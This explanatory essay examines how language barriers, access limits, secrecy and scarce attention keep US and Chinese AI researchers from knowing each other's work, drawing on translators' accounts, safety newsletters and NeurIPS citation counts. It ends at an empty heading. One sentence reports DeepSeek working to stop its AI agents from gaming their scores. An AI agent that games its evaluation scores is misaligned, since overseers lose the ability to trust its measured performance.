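# How language, geography and separate research communities limit what AI researchers know of each other's work

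## How knowledge of AI research travels between regions

Researchers work on artificial intelligence in most parts of the world, but findings from one region often reach another late, in part or not at all. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counted 459,932 English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at a Chinese organisation, a quarter of the total. It counted 261,681, or 14%, with an author at an American organisation, and these were cited more often, an average of 33.9 times against 22.3. At least three in five articles had no recorded author in either country. Most studies of how AI knowledge crosses borders nevertheless concern the United States and China, which also produce most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

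### The channels

The quickest formal way for research to reach other countries is the preprint, a paper that its authors post online before peer review. AI researchers mostly use arXiv, a free server also used by physicists, mathematicians and others. According to Physics Today (2026), it holds nearly three million papers and receives about 24,000 more each month. A reader in São Paulo can open a preprint from Seoul the day it is posted, but may not find it among so many others. Peer reviewers select papers for the big conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML are the best known in machine learning), which gives readers elsewhere some idea where to look. Authors also meet at these conferences and tell each other things they would not write down.

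Companies that build large models often skip peer review and instead post a technical report, in which they choose what to disclose about how they built and tested a model. Some also release the weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download the model and run it. Many people call this "open source", but People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights. Foreign researchers with the weights can test the model, adapt it and study its insides, but may still not know how its makers produced it. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with a full recipe for its training data.

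Even so, model weights move easily between regions. In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads. Researchers build on the models they can download. At the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one. That figure comes from the company's autumn survey, which 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) reported to Chinese readers. However, Hugging Face also found that models and datasets are used mostly in the region where they were made. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that Chinese models are widely used by developers and in research preprints in both the US and China, but less in commercial settings.

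The technology press is another channel, as the Chinese article on the autumn survey shows. Hugging Face dated the original, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), 30 November. The news portal ifeng (凤凰网) had the summary online at 8:14 the next morning, Beijing time, with the charts redrawn in Chinese. Developers now tend to share a large release through several channels at once. When Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it published the weights, a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, and described its gains in computing efficiency in a statement on the messaging service WeChat, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

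Students, new employees and researchers returning home after years abroad carry knowledge that documents leave out, such as which experiments failed and which settings turned out to matter. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list returnees among the sources of Chinese capability that derive from the United States, along with espionage, smuggled chips and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). They write about American policy and think distillation deserves the most attention. But a developer can copy an ability through distillation without learning how the other company achieved it. Researchers also share knowledge privately, in messages between former classmates, at dinners after workshops and in unofficial meetings between experts from different countries. These conversations are probably the most candid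 channel, and they leave the least record.

### English as the common language

The formal channels run almost entirely in English. About 1% of arXiv submissions are in another language, and since 11 February 2026 the server has required a full English version of every paper. Previously, an English abstract was enough. Its advisers told Physics Today that volunteer moderators cannot judge papers in languages they don't read, and that English reaches more people. Free, adequate translation software also contributed to the decision. French mathematicians led the protests, and one commenter replied that people will read an important article in any language. A 2005 paper in French on algebraic geometry, with 1,212 citations, offers some support for that view, but few papers are important enough for it to apply.

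Researchers' careers in China have depended on publishing in English. Leading universities required publication in internationally indexed journals, most of them in English, for doctorates and promotions, and authors could earn cash for it. In *The anglicization of science in China* (2024), Li, Zheng and Ni examined 2.2 million papers from projects approved between 2010 and 2015 by the National Natural Science Foundation, the country's main funder of basic science. Two thirds of the papers were in English. Among conference papers in the foundation's information sciences division, which is largely computer science, the share was 92.7%. Across all fields, it rose from 53.4% in 2010 to 80.3% in 2020. Part of that rise comes from the sample, since teams publish more in English late in a project and by 2020 every project was at or past its end. But newer projects also used more English than older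 ones at the same stage, so the sample doesn't explain the whole rise. The figures end just as the government began to discourage universities from judging researchers by those indexes.

Most of the papers that remain in Chinese are not duplicates of English ones. Comparing titles within each project, Li and colleagues found a close match in the other language for only 2% of the English papers and 3% of the Chinese ones. When a matched pair came out in different years, the Chinese version more often came first. Someone who reads only the English papers probably misses little about core AI methods, where the conference papers are in English anyway. They are likely to miss more from the foundation's management division, which includes economics and public administration, because nearly two thirds of its papers were in Chinese.

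Standard counts of AI research miss much of this. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers only articles with an English title or abstract, and its sources omit many Chinese journals. ETO's figure of a quarter for China is also a share of English-language articles. CSET's *Counting AI Research*, from the Georgetown centre that ETO is part of, compares totals with and without CNKI, the large Chinese academic database, because including it can change the result.

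English is less dominant outside research papers. Interviews with founders and engineers, policy debates, industry news, domestic journals and many theses appear in the language of the country that produces them, because they are meant for people there. An official in Tokyo who drafts AI rules has to persuade other officials in Japanese, and an engineer who talks to a reporter in Shenzhen has Chinese customers and recruits in mind. Companies publish selectively in English, choosing it for what they want foreigners to use. Moonshot, for example, announced its newest model in English on Kimi's website.

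### Blind spots and their four causes

A blind spot is work or a fact that exists in one region's AI community but that researchers or decision-makers elsewhere do not know about or do not take into account. A ministry that has a foreign study on file but plans without considering it therefore has a blind spot. Blind spots have four causes, and each needs a different remedy. The examples that follow are invented.

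Some research doesn't travel because it is kept secret. If a company in California finds a way to train its model for half the money and tells no one, researchers at a rival company across the street know as little about it as researchers in Paris. More translators wouldn't help, since only the company can disclose the method, either by choice or because a law or an agreement requires it to.

An access problem arises when work has been released but some people can't get to it. For example, a student in Wuhan might write a thesis on how a safety filter fails, and the university's database might accept logins only from inside China. A colleague in Berlin who reads Chinese could then see only the title. A licence or a copy on a public server would give that colleague access. If the work is a conference talk and border restrictions keep a researcher from attending, the researcher needs a visa.

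Language is the barrier when anyone can get the material but only some people can understand it. Suppose an engineer in Seoul spends an hour on a Korean podcast explaining why her team gave up on a chip design, and a team in Zurich with no Korean speakers then spends a year on the same design. Translation solves this problem and has become cheap, but someone still has to guess that the episode is worth translating.

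A paper can be free and easy to read and still have no effect because it gets too little attention. If a group in Hanoi posts a preprint in good English, researchers in Boston may not open it, or may distrust the result because they don't know the university. Translating more papers would only add to the number competing for attention. An editor, reviewer or colleague whose judgement readers already trust would help. Download figures from Hugging Face give a sense of how scarce attention is. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of the company's summer survey, 85.6% of the models there have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in their lifetime, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads.

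More than one cause can affect the same work. The thesis from Wuhan is in Chinese, so opening the database would not help a second colleague in Berlin who reads no Chinese, and even a translation might go unread. With any of the four causes, an outside observer sees only that nobody abroad mentions the work.

### Where frontier AI is made in late 2026

The strongest models come from American companies that do not publish the weights of their best systems, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies lead among those that do publish weights. Mozilla recorded that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and open models held the next four. Some models move from closed to open. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's model 55 points and lists it as a proprietary model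 of October 2026, but People's Daily reported that Moonshot had released the full weights by late November. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) placed it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. According to 凤凰网, leading open models reach comparable scores on some benchmarks two to five months after closed ones, though on one test of scientific work the open score was 13% and the closed score 63%. Other prominent Chinese publishers of weights are Alibaba (with its Qwen models), DeepSeek and Zhipu (GLM). In the West, Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection all released open models in the autumn, and OpenAI and Google have released open models alongside their closed ones. However, 华尔街见闻 reported that most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of the year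 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

American and Chinese AI researchers can each miss much of the other side's work, though not necessarily to the same extent or for the same reasons. Much of what outsiders do not know about the leading American models is secret, so a professor in Ohio lacks it as much as one in Beijing. Chinese developers also keep secrets, including their training data, but they publish more of their best models. A larger share of what English speakers miss about Chinese work is therefore probably public, in interviews and trade news that they cannot read or do not look for. Observers commonly add that Chinese researchers read English work far more than English speakers read Chinese work. If so, American companies would have to disclose more to close the gap on one side, and English speakers would have to translate and read more Chinese work to close it on the other.

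### What each kind of evidence can show

People who read both literatures can name specific things that one side missed, and often explain why. *China's AI Involution*, a 2025 article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, describes Chinese AI as "largely opaque to Western observers" and cites robotics as a race the West hears little about. Such accounts cannot establish how common these misses are, and some come from people who earn their living by explaining one side to the other.

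*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compares three decades of citation and collaboration links with randomised versions of the same links, and finds that the United States and China have long diverged into two poles. Citation counts cover far more papers than anyone could read, but they do not show why an author left a paper out. Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are 'Isolated'* (2019) reported that the publisher Elsevier had described Chinese AI researchers as relatively isolated, and that one of its executives attributed this partly to the language barrier. That explanation is plausible, but citation counts alone could not confirm it.

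Surveys rely on researchers' own accounts of what they read and in which languages, and these are not always accurate. Experiments are better at finding causes. If two randomly chosen groups rate the same abstract under different country names, a consistent difference in the ratings must come from the name. However, rating abstracts for a study is quite different from choosing what to read in everyday work.

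Sometimes an outside event, such as one country blocking a website, affects one group of researchers but not a similar one. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of how much access helps researchers in their ordinary work. This estimate is specific to that event and those researchers, and may not apply to AI research or to other barriers.

A case study can show who published what, who noticed it, and when. DeepSeek, whose R1 model went viral in January 2025, is the obvious candidate, but its fame makes it a poor guide to what happens to ordinary papers.

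Attendance figures, visa refusals and joint statements show who attended conferences and dialogues and what they were willing to sign, but there is little record of what participants learned from each other.

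## What translators and close observers report

The claim that Chinese speakers follow AI in English far more closely than English speakers follow AI in Chinese owes much to one translator, Jeffrey Ding. In 2019 Ding, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wrote up the lessons of a year spent on ChinAI, his weekly newsletter of translations, and the news site TechNode ran a version. His first lesson was the "language asymmetry". When something big came out in English, Chinese outlets translated and analysed it within a day or two. His examples were a report on malicious uses of AI, an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and any breakthrough at DeepMind or OpenAI.

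Ding attributed the speed to competition. China's technology press was growing quickly, and he thought many of its outlets were outpacing Western ones in content and scale. Many of the articles he translated came from Xinzhiyuan, Leiphone and Jiqizhixin. Outlets like these have reason to cover a new OpenAI result quickly, because it is free material that readers want and a rival may publish it that night. An editor in New York has less to gain from covering a new result from a Hangzhou company, since few readers know the company and few reporters can read the announcement.

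Researchers' reading habits add to the imbalance. In the McKinsey Global Institute podcast *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, host Michael Chui said that many Chinese developers read and even co-write English papers, but that very few Western practitioners can keep up with what comes out in Chinese, though much of it is public. His co-host likened this to a one-way mirror. Ding explained that his newsletter grew out of texts that few Western analysts had looked at. One was an openly available 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a government think tank. He translated parts of it and emailed them to colleagues, who wanted more.

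In *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Ding compared relying on foreign coverage of Chinese AI to a German relying on *Der Spiegel* to learn about Silicon Valley, which he thought would be inadequate even if the magazine had three people there. He estimated that about 60% of what he read on Chinese AI was in Mandarin. But he credited foreign correspondents with stories that China's censored media cannot run, so someone who read only the Chinese press would have gaps too.

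Ding's second lesson was that Western observers who didn't read Chinese sources consistently overrated Chinese AI. In English headlines, China's technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley, while a Chinese essay based on interviews with Tencent insiders described a company whose departments hoarded customer data and whose engineers working only on algorithms were "pitifully few". A writer for the Chinese site Huxiu argued that, of the four giants, only Baidu and Huawei were really doing AI. Chinese companies have become much stronger since, but readers who can't follow the local press still miss its criticisms as well as the achievements it reports.

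### What reaches Chinese readers

Ding's "day or two" still held in September 2026, at least for dramatic news. On 8 September, the American outlet Axios reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese texts on his blog, found the story in a Global Times report that Guangming Online had posted on the morning of the 10th. The Chinese report kept the important qualification that the researchers were not warning of an imminent high-level threat. Global Times and Guangming Online belong to the state or party press, so the technology sites that Ding described are not the only outlets picking up such news. But predictions of human extinction are news anywhere, and a harder test is whether long arguments also reach Chinese readers, and how accurately.

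AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) comes closer to meeting that test. Its author, a fellow at the same Centre for the Governance of AI, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed at least one of four long Western essays predicting superintelligent AI within a few years.

| Essay | Argument | Chinese sources found |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
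| *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner) | The US should keep its lead through a huge national project | 13 |
| *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A scenario of a US–China race | over 20 |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | over 20 |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The author estimates a total readership above a million for *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. *Situational Awareness* got a second wave of coverage about a year after it appeared, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making money. The essay on deterrence did worst. The author suspects its subject is more sensitive and duller for an audience that mainly wants to hear what AI will do.

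Xinzhiyuan (AI Era in English) and Jiqizhixin (Synced), two of the outlets that Ding relied on in 2019, now have millions of followers each on WeChat, and the author rates their coverage among the best. AI Era summarised Amodei's essay the day after he published it. Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the essay they described. The author found the tone serious and mostly sympathetic, even though Amodei is a prominent supporter of limits on chip exports to China.

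Chinese sources often left out the passages about China. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay. One translation, by a headhunting firm, replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". AI Era published a timeline of *AI 2027* with everything about China removed. The financial site 华尔街见闻 translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the party as a threat. The author thinks editors probably made these cuts themselves, because the originals are freely accessible in China and some Chinese writers did discuss the passages. That seems likely, though censorship still constrains editors who cut what they guess a censor would object to.

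The study shows that famous essays reach a large Chinese audience. The author chose essays that English readers already talked about, so it can't show how a good but obscure one would fare. View counts also don't show who the readers were. Nathan Labenz, who hosts an American podcast about AI, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and described the trip in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. He asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether people there read *AI 2027*. The professor said they didn't, because it was "too political". Labenz's account gives organisers of US–China dialogues a reason to check whether participants know such ideas, although the AI Frontiers author suggests they can assume that participants who follow technology know them well.

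On the same trip, Labenz saw good evidence that Chinese safety researchers know Western technical work. He attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where speakers' slides credited Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research and other Western groups that test or study AI models. The speakers named research centres in Berkeley and London that they hoped to emulate. Labenz also learned that a large Chinese technology company has an AI agent survey American safety debates and report on them every day. He doesn't name the company because he promised anonymity to everyone he met.

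Foreign ideas have also influenced Chinese law. Matt Sheehan (2024) traced the origins of China's AI regulations for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He found that while officials were working on the rules, Chinese academics, journalists, companies and even state media were studying foreign debates and adapting what they found useful. Their sources included New York City's requirements for algorithmic transparency and deepfake videos made by BuzzFeed News. Technology companies also lobbied over wording, and persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes". Sheehan thinks this openness helps Chinese regulators, who will take a useful idea even from a rival, and gives Americans some influence.

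The AI Frontiers author thinks the safety essays could reach policymakers by the same route. That is possible, but the author traced no Chinese rule back to any of the four. Officials would also find much less to adapt in a forecast of superintelligence than in a city's transparency requirement.

### What reaches English readers

The most systematic effort to inform foreigners about AI safety in China comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing group that advises companies, tests models and publishes in English and Chinese. Its October 2023 report started from the premise that international understanding of the subject "remains limited", according to the summary in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. The next edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and 11 research groups that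 wrote a substantial portion of them.

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The edition listed 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab contributed to about a tenth of the papers. Monthly counts vary, but both are far above the 2024 average. Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. That range is so wide that the comparison mainly shows that China's output is not negligible.

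Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* also reported that China's main AI standards body had set up a working group on AI safety, and that a state-backed testing institution had added frontier risks to its benchmark. Concordia's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* described a Chinese report on AI agents that proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The autumn issues listed in Concordia's *AI Safety in China* covered a regulator's warnings about loss of control and biological risks, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from gaming their scores.

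Few people seem to read Concordia AI's newsletter directly. A copy of *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) shows "Over 1,000 subscribers", while millions follow AI Era or Synced. The comparison is a little unfair, since a policy newsletter can do its job with a thousand readers if they are the right ones, and it may have more by now. Concordia has certainly met some of the right people. According to Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (2026), a delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI in October 2026. Google DeepMind has also taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

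Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said the Americans most wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. No report could settle the first question, but Concordia has been writing reports on something close to the second since 2023. Perhaps the Americans had read them and wanted to hear the answer from a person, but it is at least as likely that most hadn't read them.

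The Tsinghua hub is a clearer example of Chinese work going unnoticed in English. Labenz and his team searched for English coverage of its launch and found only the university's own announcement in Chinese. Other Chinese work does get noticed. When Shanghai AI Lab published a study of about 100 pages on the safety of some 20 Chinese and Western models, Import AI, an American research newsletter, reported that the findings resembled those of Western labs. And when Xi Jinping, China's leader, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Sheehan's full English translation of his speech, with 29 footnotes, was dated the conference's first day. A Chinese text can reach English readers as fast as an American one if the speaker is important enough and a specialist is ready to translate it.

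Translation doesn't ensure that readers will take a text seriously. Sheehan argues that foreign commentators tend either to dismiss China's AI regulations as meaningless, because the party can ignore its own rules, or to use them as a prop in domestic arguments. Labenz describes an American habit of answering any proposed safety rule with the claim that China would never slow down. Yet he says that for roughly six months in 2023, Chinese regulators kept companies with models like ChatGPT from launching them while officials wrote standards. Because that delay was public, people who don't know of it or leave it out are limited by what they pay attention to.

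A reader can also take Chinese policy too much at face value. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that some of what the Chinese state means by AI safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies, and that the party's political goals constrain companies and scientists. This is easy to miss because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so not every policy that uses it is a step towards controlling dangerous AI. Ding now often translates it as "safety/security".

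Some of the information outsiders lack has not been published in Chinese either. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to just 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results out by launch. The companies may have tested others privately, but without published results translators have nothing to translate. Outside testers can fill part of the gap. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is an evaluation that DeepSeek paid for but, according to Concordia, did not review, revise or veto.

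China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes launched in February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its early website was only in English, but foreigners who read it still could not learn how the institute worked. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* found broken links and no clear sign of whether the institute was a formal government office or would have a secretariat.

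### Models on Chinese-only platforms

The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch project, rates how open supposedly open AI models are. Its contributor Blankvoort (2025) explained in *The Chinese-Western divide in AI* that Chinese developers put most major releases on Hugging Face but also use two Chinese platforms, ModelScope and WiseModel. Following those platforms requires reading Chinese, so lesser-known models often go unnoticed, and to Western observers a new one sometimes just "appears". He also thinks some research, such as work on how best to split Chinese characters into the units that a model processes, has stayed largely within China.

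Blankvoort's count suggests that ten companies dominate Chinese open-source AI, but he admits that it may be biased for this reason. It would have missed a small developer who publishes only on ModelScope. Better-known statistics have the same weakness. The ATOM Project, a campaign for more American open models, calculated that Chinese models were the basis for over 40% of new adaptations on Hugging Face each month, compared with 15% for Meta's, according to MINT Research's *Model Capabilities and Open-Model Markets* (2026). Those figures exclude adaptations that Chinese developers post only on Chinese platforms.

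It is hard to say how much the missing models matter. Most models on Hugging Face have hardly any downloads either, so a typical model that trackers miss on WiseModel probably matters little to anyone abroad. The gaps hurt the occasional specialist who repeats work that someone in China has finished. Blankvoort says that while building the index, his team found duplicated work and few resources that covered the whole field.

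### A Chinese explanation

The Chinese essay *中国论文数量全球第一，为什么西方还是没人看？* (Huxiu, 2026) (roughly, "China publishes the most papers in the world, so why does nobody in the West read them?") describes three barriers. Western scholars search English-language databases, while many Chinese clinical, engineering and agricultural results are in Chinese ones. Short of time, they also judge papers by the name of the university or journal, and news of past fraud makes them distrust names they don't know. Since the American government's investigations of researchers with links to China, some also find it safer not to engage with Chinese colleagues' work. The author thinks these barriers reinforce each other, because people who can't read Chinese don't search, and what they have heard about fraud persuades them that searching would be pointless anyway.

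The essay opens with Tu Youyou, who won a Nobel Prize in 2015 for discovering the malaria drug artemisinin. The author says Western scientists overlooked the discovery for nearly two decades because the paper was in Chinese. But Tu worked within a secret military programme that did not publish the drug's chemical structure until 1977, so secrecy caused some of that delay. The author argues more convincingly that many Chinese papers are padding written to meet publication targets, but that this is no reason to ignore the rest.

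The essay is about science in general, and the language barrier it describes first is lower in AI, where most of the important conference papers are in English. Distrust and political caution could affect an English paper just as much. The author similarly argues that Western scholars can no longer blame language, now that instant machine translation is everywhere. But the essay offers no evidence of what those scholars read, and its account of their motives is a plausible guess.

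### How far to trust the witnesses

Nearly everyone quoted here chose to work on the gap between Chinese and English. They know it well, but they also have reasons to think it important. Ding asks readers to support his newsletter, and Concordia sells advice. Translators also pick the texts most worth translating, so their readers see interesting work that the West had missed, but not the larger amount of dull work that it lost nothing by missing.

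These observers also have ties to each other and share sources, so their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than agreement among unconnected observers would be. The AI Frontiers author worked at Ding's old centre and uses Sheehan's account to explain how the essays might influence policy. Labenz takes his paper counts from Concordia and his text of Xi's speech from Sheehan.

Ding's claim is also seven years old, and software has since taken over much of the translator's work. Peng publishes a weekly English digest of Chinese AI news, which an AI agent drafts and he checks (*DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, 2026). In a quiet week in October 2026, it drew on 132 stories, 68 in Chinese. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, translates policy documents, including a draft regulation on ethics reviews that ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) points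 readers to. English speakers can now follow Chinese AI far more easily than in 2019.

Translations are still scarce and often late. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* features a safety report from November 2025 that Ding translated the following year, after readers had voted for it. A weekly newsletter whose subscribers choose the main text can't keep up with an industry of competing news sites. Software can read faster, but someone has to set it up, and Labenz doubts that many American companies have an AI agent reading the Chinese safety debate every morning.

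Even perfect news coverage would leave out most of what a laboratory knows. Chinese readers of the Anthropic story learned about three researchers' fears but not about how the company trains its models. At an event connected with the World AI Conference, Labenz saw a talk on isolating a model's dangerous abilities in separate parts that a developer could switch off. It reminded him strongly of work that an American team had just published with Anthropic. He and his team looked for a paper on the Chinese work in English and Chinese and found none, so only people who attended the talk or heard his podcast are likely to know of it. He believes the two teams arrived at the idea independently, but without a paper he had no citations to check.

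### What Chinese readers may misjudge

People can read a great deal about another country and still misjudge it. When China issued its national AI plan in 2017, many Western observers decided that they had to catch up. Ding told Wiblin and Harris that Chinese strategists thought China was behind, because the Obama administration had published three white papers on AI the year before and Japan looked like a robot superpower. Both sides had the other's documents but mistook plans for achievements. Ding suspects that bureaucratic interest played a part, since an agency that says its country is losing can ask for more money.

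Chinese readers today may also misjudge how typical the Americans they read are. The essays that spread most widely come from a small circle around the leading AI companies, and some of that circle's habits are unusual even in the United States. When Labenz asked the Chinese professor whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe over lunch, the professor said no and wondered whether Americans really did that. A few do, but someone who knew the United States mainly through AI Era might well think it was common.

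Motives are even harder to judge from a distance, especially through edited translations. Someone who has read Amodei's essay only in the 华尔街见闻 version knows his fears about powerful AI but not that he regards the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. That reader would probably find his later call for a coordinated slowdown more straightforward than it is. Beijing went to the other extreme in September 2026, when the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Amodei's support for chip controls gives some basis for suspecting an American plan to hold China back. But that same month President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, which is hard to reconcile with such a plan.

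## Citation counts: who cites whom in AI research

If American researchers follow Chinese work as little as the translators say, they should rarely cite it. Citations are only a rough measure of attention, since researchers read papers they never cite and cite some they have barely opened. But every paper has a reference list, and counting citations across thousands of papers avoids relying on what a few observers happened to notice.

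In *One Venue, Two Conferences*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022) counted citations in NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021. Their results are dated, because the period ended before ChatGPT's release, but they remain the most direct measurement of how much American and Chinese AI researchers cited each other at a conference where both published.

The researchers began with 9,460 papers and looked up the authors' institutions in AMiner, a Chinese database of researchers. They dropped 4,038 papers because AMiner had no record of any of their authors. They also left out the laboratories of multinational companies such as Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Huawei, because the data seldom showed which country an author worked in. Finally, they dropped papers from outside the United States, China and Europe, and papers whose authors came from more than one of those regions. That left 1,792 papers, 19% of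 the original number. About 6% of the 1,792 were European.

| Papers from | Share of the 1,792 papers | Share of American authors' citations | Share of Chinese authors' citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 41% | 34% |
| China | 34% | 9% | 21% |

If researchers cited another country's papers in proportion to their number, that country's share of citations divided by its share of papers would be 1. The ratio is about 0.26 (9 divided by 34) for American citations of Chinese papers and about 0.57 (34 divided by 60) for Chinese citations of American papers, so both groups fell short of proportional citation, the Americans by much more.

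The ratios look worse than they are because almost nobody could have reached 1 in these data. The citation shares in each column add up to far less than 100%, presumably because many references were to papers from other regions or to papers that Zhao and colleagues could not assign to a region. Even when citing papers from their own country, American authors had a ratio of only 0.68 and Chinese authors 0.62.

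Comparing how often the two groups cited the same papers is more informative. American work received 41% of American citations and 34% of Chinese ones, so Chinese authors cited it about 83% as much as Americans did. Chinese work received 21% of Chinese citations and 9% of American ones, so Americans cited it only 43% as much as Chinese authors did. Some citations within each country are authors citing their own earlier papers, which affects the Chinese figure of 21% more because it is smaller. If one reference in twenty were a self-citation, removing them would raise the 83% and 43% to about 94% and 56%. The imbalance would be smaller but still in the direction Ding described.

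### What the missing papers change

The discarded papers are the biggest weakness. Zhao and colleagues lost 43% of their papers for lack of author information, and they warn that using a Chinese database probably left them with too many Chinese papers. The overrepresentation looks large, since Chinese institutions produced 13.6% of all NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5% in 2021, but 34% of the final set. Using 17.5% instead of 34% would double the ratio from 0.26 to about 0.51. That may overcorrect, because the same database was used to identify who wrote the cited papers and so may have inflated the 9% too. Either way, 0.26 is imprecise. The comparison between two groups of authors is more reliable because it doesn't use the shares of the set.

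Many of the cited papers also came from earlier years, when China published less. The 34% figure therefore overstates the share of Chinese papers available to cite, and the 60% figure understates the American share. Correcting for age would make American authors look less neglectful of Chinese work, and Chinese authors more neglectful of American work.

The other exclusions probably made the two communities look more separate than they were. Zhao and colleagues removed all teams with members in both China and the United States, which are likely to know both literatures, and companies that employ people in both countries. But they counted every university laboratory in the United States as American, including some made up almost entirely of Chinese students. These laboratories probably cite more Chinese work than others do, so Zhao and colleagues think the division may be larger than they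 measured.

Americans cited European papers more often than Chinese ones, although the set contained six times as many Chinese papers. This comparison is weaker than it seems because European researchers often publish with Americans. Excluding papers by mixed teams probably removed many European papers from the set, while older European papers could still be cited.

### Papers in English that go uncited

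NeurIPS papers are in English, so a language barrier can't explain why Americans cited so little of the Chinese work presented there. They also cited papers published elsewhere, and a few of those papers may have been in Chinese, but Li and colleagues' figures on conference papers suggest that these were rare. Chinese researchers who published at NeurIPS presumably read English, yet they cited American work somewhat less than Americans did.

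Of the four causes of blind spots, that leaves mainly attention, which language can affect indirectly. Zhao and colleagues mention a prominent professor who advised students on Twitter to avoid talks by Chinese authors, on the grounds that they would be hard to understand or of poor quality. They also say that Chinese researchers often talk and eat in separate groups at conferences. Students who skip these talks and don't meet the researchers have fewer reasons to read their papers, even if the papers are in good English.

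Zhang (2022) covered the study for the South China Morning Post in *China-US divide extends to AI, both in research and real life*, and wrote that under-citation indicates "a deliberate attempt to avoid highlighting related work". Zhao and colleagues did not claim that, and citation counts can't show motives.

Part of the gap exists because the two communities worked on different problems, not because they didn't know each other's work. Tracking several people or objects through a video was an active topic in China, while criticism of the misuse of biometric data led many North American researchers to avoid working on it. Researchers who don't work on tracking have little reason to cite papers about it. The reverse was true of research on AI fairness, where Americans dominated the main conference and few Chinese researchers took part.

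Differences in topic explain less when anyone could use the method. Zhao and colleagues give two examples. Deep Forests, from Nanjing University, builds layers of decision trees as an alternative to neural networks. It had over 600 citations, mostly Chinese. PCANet, a simple architecture for classifying images, came from a laboratory in Singapore and had 1,200 citations, largely from Chinese or other East Asian institutions. Most papers never get 600 citations, so it is striking that so few of these came from the West. Perhaps Western researchers looked at both methods and preferred what they had. Zhao and colleagues didn't look for American methods that failed to catch on in China, so we can't tell from these two examples which side misses more.

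Their third example concerns ethics. Duke University withdrew a dataset for tracking people across several cameras because the researchers who made it had filmed students without consent. Researchers in China continued to use it, along with a similar dataset from Tsinghua University. They may not have heard the objection, or they may have disagreed with it. Zhao and colleagues say nobody can know whether American arguments would have persuaded the researchers in China, because the Americans never discussed the matter with them. The first draft of NeurIPS's code of ethics had no author based in Asia.

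### Larger counts and patents

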